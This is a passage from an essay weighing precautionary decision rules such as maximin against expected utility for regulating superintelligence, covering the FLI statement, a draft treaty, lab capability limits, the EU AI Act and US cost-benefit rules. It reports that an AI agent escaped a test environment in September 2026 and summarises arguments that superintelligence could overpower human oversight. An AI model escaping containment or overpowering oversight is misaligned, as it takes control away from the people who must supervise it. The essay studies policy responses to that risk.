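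For someone with the same attitude, the break-even probability of catastrophe from superintelligence is about 18% if today's world is worth 60. Even someone this cautious would proceed if the probability were 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

One objection is that the principle is lopsided, because people who end up well off could complain that a bolder choice would have made them even better off. Buchak admits she can't explain the asymmetry but thinks it matches how people judge such complaints. An alternative is to assume that strangers have average attitudes to risk. She allows this if the average is good evidence of what they would want, but doubts that present attitudes are good evidence of what future people would want.

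AI is a harder case than her climate example, in which the disaster falls mainly on future people and present people lose relatively little. She leaves open what to do when a policy might bring wonderful results for present people, who are known to be fairly willing to take risks, and terrible results for future people. Superintelligence could be such a case, since a patient with an incurable disease may be eager to take the risk for the chance of a cure. Extinction also differs from climate change because it would prevent future people from existing, so it isn't obvious that anyone who risks it is choosing for them.

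### What groups choose behind a veil of ignorance

Experiments provide some evidence about ordinary attitudes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, put groups of five students in something like Rawls's original position. The students, from universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, considered four principles for distributing income:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible, which stood for Rawls's difference principle.
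- Make the average income as high as possible, as Harsanyi recommended.
- Make the average as high as possible after guaranteeing everyone a minimum.
- Make the average as high as possible after limiting the gap between richest and poorest.

In the basic version, students had to pass a test on the principles. They then practised by choosing a principle in four situations and drawing an income class from a bag, earning $1 for every $10,000 of income. Finally, each group discussed the principles and tried to agree on one by secret ballot. If a group agreed, it received a distribution that fitted its principle; otherwise it received one at random. Either way, each student got a random income from that distribution.

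Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose the highest average alone, and only one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. The minimums averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the North American sites and $19,700 in Poland. About 57% of the students ranked the guaranteed minimum first at the start, and about 70% did after their group's decision, so discussion strengthened a preference most of them already had.

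*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents, which favoured the same principle even more heavily. The agents' judgements varied with the underlying model and the language of their instructions, so the results add little to the evidence about people.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who explains that people insure their houses because losing one with no money to replace it would be a calamity. They will accept a small loss to rule that out. Maximin would also require them to give up large gains to raise the minimum a little further, but they have no reason to do this once they are safe from calamity.

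This explanation fits extinction in one respect, because extinction is obviously a calamity. But the students were playing for a few dollars. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the stakes feel higher by lowering the worst incomes and raising the best, and by giving students a $40 credit from which they could lose money. Neither change significantly affected the minimum that groups chose. This is mild evidence that small changes in stakes don't matter much, but no laboratory experiment could test how people would choose if their lives depended on it.

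Income and survival also differ in structure. In an unequal society, somebody is certain to be poor, and the rich can pay taxes to support them. If superintelligence causes extinction, everyone dies, and nobody in a world where things went well can send help. The students could guarantee a minimum income by accepting a modest cut in the average, but guaranteeing survival might require giving up superintelligence altogether. Most of the students rejected a principle that sacrificed too much for the worst-off, which is a reason not to assume they would accept a permanent halt.

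A government could rule out any option that might end in extinction and then choose the remaining option with the highest expected utility. With only two options, and extinction possible only if people proceed, this gives the same answer as maximin, even if today's world has a utility of 1. The government could instead rule out only options with more than, say, a 1% chance of extinction. This can allow a risky option with large potential gains, but somebody then has to show whether each option's risk is above 1%.

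## Turning a precautionary verdict into policy

If the evidence can't show whether a system's risk is above or below a limit such as 1%, the side that has to prove its case loses. Nobody can yet prove superintelligence safe or dangerous, so a law that puts the burden of proof on developers effectively bans it, while one that puts the burden on regulators lets developers go ahead. The law also has to specify what evidence would end a restriction and what to do about countries or companies that ignore the restriction.

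### A prohibition with two conditions

The shortest proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among them.

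The burden of proof is on the people who want to build. They have to convince most of the relevant scientists that it is safe. The median member of the field gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, so the field is a long way from a consensus on safety.

This condition fits Gardiner's principle well. A follower of that principle holds back while extinction is a credible threat, and a scientific consensus on safety would be a good reason to stop considering the threat credible. Someone who maximizes expected utility might lift the prohibition much sooner. If today's world is worth 60, that person would proceed once the risk fell below 40%, even though hardly any scientist would call superintelligence safe at that level of risk.

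The requirement of public support is instead a procedural rule about consent, like Häggström's demand for democratic approval. If everyone knew that superintelligence was safe, a follower of maximin would build it, but under the Statement the public could still refuse. In the organisers' polling, reported in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo.

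The Statement requires both conditions to be met before the prohibition is lifted, but it doesn't require anyone to lift it once they are. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or what should happen if some countries ignore the prohibition. Omitting such details can help a declaration attract wide support, but a government can't enforce the prohibition without them.

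### The draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares supply many of the details in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue in the book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Someone who believes this hardly needs maximin to justify holding back, because expected utility also favours it unless today's world is almost worthless.

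The treaty is precautionary mainly about timing. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce a superintelligence, so the draft prohibits activities that materially advance towards one. The burden of proof depends on the size of a training run, measured in arithmetic operations:

| Size of training run | Default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed | None |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if a new international agency, told in advance, does not respond within 30 days | The agency can refuse, take longer or order a pause |
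| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Two thirds of the agency's council can approve uses such as medical technology |

If a developer breaks these limits without permission, the parties must assume it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says it is doing.

To enforce the limits, states would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that the agency monitors. The agency could also track the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever warned in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and might not work even then. Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of that surveillance as necessary for survival.

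The draft contains no test for ending the ban. A majority of the agency's council can change the limits on training runs, but allowing superintelligence would require an amendment, which any party can block. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a related proposal from MIRI, has a clearer end point. It would postpone superintelligence until people have developed and implemented proper safeguards, which could take decades.

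Countries that don't join would lose access to AI chips. Given credible evidence that one of them is trying to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that its own agreement would not oblige signatories to act against outsiders, but would require them to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others.

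The draft treaty permits only attacks that are necessary and proportionate. A strict follower of maximin would not require attacks to be proportionate, because a war that leaves survivors is always better than a credible chance of extinction. The restriction makes sense for someone who weighs the harm of an attack against the probability that the other country will succeed, so enforcing the treaty requires the kind of judgement that maximin was supposed to avoid.

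### The errors of signing and refusing

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the treaty to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand what they are deciding. They set out the consequences of each error. If governments wrongly refuse to sign and continue development, the result is extinction. If a government wrongly halts, its country may lose economic, medical, scientific and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that don't sign or don't comply.

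The list leaves out the possibility that a country signs and suffers extinction anyway because an outsider builds superintelligence. Without that possibility, the choice looks ideal for maximin, because one error is so much worse than the other. If it is credible, however, signing and refusing have the same worst outcome, and the case for signing depends on how much the treaty lowers the probability of extinction.

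Barrett and colleagues also think a country that signed could potentially withdraw and resume development, and that one that refused could sign later. Both would be harder than they suggest. Under the draft, a country that withdraws must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. A country that refuses can join later only if nobody has lost control of a superintelligence in the meantime.

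Barrett and colleagues divide the book's main argument into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%, just above the break-even probability for someone who values today's world at 60.

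Before signing, a government must also accept that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. The book argues for these two claims far less fully, and maximin helps little with either. A treaty, a national ban and a system of licences could all credibly fail, so they share the same worst outcome, and choosing between them requires some idea of how likely each is to work. Barrett and colleagues add that the framing leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI systems, as well as new training methods that might make superintelligence safer.

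### Limits proposed by laboratories

In their November 2026 post for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman propose capability limits rather than a ban. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The burden of proof is again on developers, but they would have to justify only passing the next limit.

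According to Constantin, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post does not specify where to set that limit, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. The blogger Stephen Downes called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism seems fair until someone other than the developer decides what counts as sufficient.

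Altman and Brockman also write that if building superintelligence meant giving up human control of the future, they would choose not to build it. This only ranks two outcomes, so it doesn't commit them to maximin. Anyone who prefers today's world to a permanent loss of control can agree, including a person who would accept a 39% risk of losing control. A decision rule also has to cover cases where it is uncertain whether people could control a superintelligence. The proposal is closest to the rule of excluding options above some level of risk and then pursuing the benefits, but it uses the word "sufficient" instead of a numerical limit.

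The limits are also difficult to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures on behalf of Anthropic, but points out that this one reflects only the first stage of training. Laboratories can make a model much more capable in the second stage, reinforcement learning, without improving its score. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models anyone can download have still improved about half as fast as usual at the same perplexity. If the leading laboratories' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Safeguards that were adequate for one model at the cap might then be inadequate for another a year later.

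OpenAI wants shared limits so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. It says that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped a test environment. That month, Lehane (2026) promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, even if its rivals carried on. But OpenAI itself decides when the risk is unacceptable.

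Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules with independent assessment, and said OpenAI had supported audits in a Massachusetts bill. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The details of such bills matter a lot, because a developer that can choose its own assessor or ignore the result bears hardly any burden of proof.

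### Promises to stop alone

Anthropic had made a firmer promise in its 2023 policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its stated reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems.

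A follower of maximin can't object to Anthropic's argument for staying in the race, because a company that stops alone may face the same worst outcome as one that continues. But the argument needs probabilities, since it depends on catastrophe being less likely if Anthropic stays. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and in Tan's model of a race, such beliefs give both sides a reason to rush. If a company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, the promise gives its rivals little reason to stop.

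A company could instead promise to stop if named rivals do the same and inspectors can confirm it. The company gives up little if the rivals refuse, and its promise gives them a reason to agree. But companies can't easily inspect each other, so they need governments to help. In July 2026, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

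### How precautionary the EU's AI Act is

The European Union's rules for dangerous technologies are often called precautionary. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the label to the EU's AI Act and notes that the principle has been part of EU treaty law since 1992. Under the Act, companies must put "high-risk" applications through testing and approval before selling them, monitor them afterwards, and be able to shut them down if they cause significant unexpected harm.

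These requirements place much of the burden of proof on companies, but they are far from maximin. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it sets lighter requirements for less risky applications. This is close to the proportionate approach the European Commission set out in 2000.

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models are milder still in one respect, because developers do not need permission to train or release them. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, though the developer can argue that it doesn't. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk. The Act does not forbid superintelligence as such. Because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, it is also unclear how far the Act covers a dangerous model that a company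 uses only internally.

AEI also counted a planned directive on AI liability, under which courts would have presumed an operator was at fault unless it proved it had taken proper care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive, so that shift in the burden of proof never became law.

### The American preference for cost-benefit analysis

In the United States, federal agencies usually have to show that the benefits of a major regulation justify its costs. The White House's Office of Management and Budget gives instructions for this analysis in Circular A-4. The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

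The change matters for distant catastrophes. The 2003 version has agencies discount future effects at 3% and 7% a year, while the revision used 2%. A loss 50 years from now counts for about 3% of the same loss today at a 7% rate, and about 37% at a 2% rate.

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Institute for Law and AI, 2022), Phillips-Robins proposed adding guidance on catastrophic and existential risks to the circular. He rejected maximin for reasons much like Harsanyi's. For example, maximin would require a regulator to reject a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, because of a 0.001% chance that the trials had missed a serious safety problem.

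His more practical objection is that an official cannot use maximin to decide which pandemic precautions to fund, or how much to spend on them, because no policy rules out a pandemic. This is convincing for pandemics but less so for superintelligence, where an effective worldwide halt might remove the main danger. The objection still applies to any government choosing among partial measures such as audits and capability limits.

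Cost-benefit analysis could justify very strict rules for AI. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. On that figure, a $100 billion regulation would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 0.017 percentage points. However, the burden of proof would be on the regulator to defend that reduction, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. The lack of evidence about AI therefore makes it harder to regulate, even though it is also a reason to worry.

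Phillips-Robins wants agencies to support such figures with a plausible argument in words, because the numbers are unreliable when a tiny probability of an enormous loss dominates the result. He thinks a claim that a policy could save ten lives may be believable, but a claim that it could save billions suggests an error in the evaluation. This is sensible advice about speculative threats, but applying it too readily to AI would lead officials to distrust estimates simply because the stakes are high, even though many experts put the probability of catastrophe at several percent or more.

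The circular also covers only official rulemaking. An agency that does nothing about AI need not show that inaction is worth the risk, and Congress could pass a ban without that analysis. To make neglect more visible, Phillips-Robins proposed an executive order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work. He would also tell them not to ignore a risk just because its probability is below an arbitrary threshold.

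### The case for regulating one application at a time

AEI objects to precautionary regulation of AI altogether. It argues that the existing frameworks were designed for an earlier kind of AI, which analysed large datasets, and do not suit generative models such as ChatGPT. It prefers case-based rules for specific applications. It also cites critics who say that the precautionary principle distorts regulators' priorities, justifies protectionism and stifles innovation.

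There are good reasons to regulate AI by use. The same model can write poems and advise people about their medication, and a rule about medical advice doesn't need to cover poetry. If the rule proves too weak, regulators can strengthen it after the first injuries.

The best answer is that nobody could regulate case by case after an AI catastrophe, because that approach works when the harm is limited and leaves people able to learn from it. Case-based regulation also needs an application to regulate, but a company might lose control of a model during testing, before the model has any customers. One of AEI's own examples of precaution is drug approval, in which companies must show that a drug meets safety standards before they can sell it. Few people would abolish that requirement, even though it delays useful treatments and a bad drug can't kill everyone.

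Drug approval is a good precedent for putting the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't show that they could ever meet it. A company can try a new drug on a few volunteers first, and no similar trial exists for superintelligence. The answer also leaves AEI's approach intact for most uses of AI, where mistakes are recoverable.

### A checklist for restrictions

Anyone drafting or judging a restriction on advanced AI can ask four questions about it:

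- *Is it proportionate?* A restriction should cover only systems that could credibly contribute to a catastrophe, and should allow exceptions for safe uses, as the draft treaty does for medical technology. This guards against the failure in Rawls's counterexample, where a follower of maximin gives up an enormous gain to protect almost nothing.
- *Can people reverse it?* The countries that agreed to a halt should be able to relax it together, but none should be able to break out alone. If every country has a veto over ending the halt, one government can turn a delay into a permanent loss of the benefits.
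- *When is the next review?* On a fixed date, a named body should have to decide whether the restriction is still needed and publish its reasons. Otherwise a halt may continue simply because nobody gets round to ending it. The draft treaty provides for a conference every three years, but only to review whether the treaty is achieving its purposes. If the reviewers can't agree, the restriction should stay in place, since people can still end an unnecessary halt later.
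- *What would lift it?* The rule should specify in advance what evidence is enough and who, other than the developer, will judge it. Without such a test, developers can declare their own safeguards sufficient, and opponents can always ask for more proof. The test should also be one that a safe system could pass, because otherwise the restriction is a permanent ban, and its supporters should have to defend it as one.
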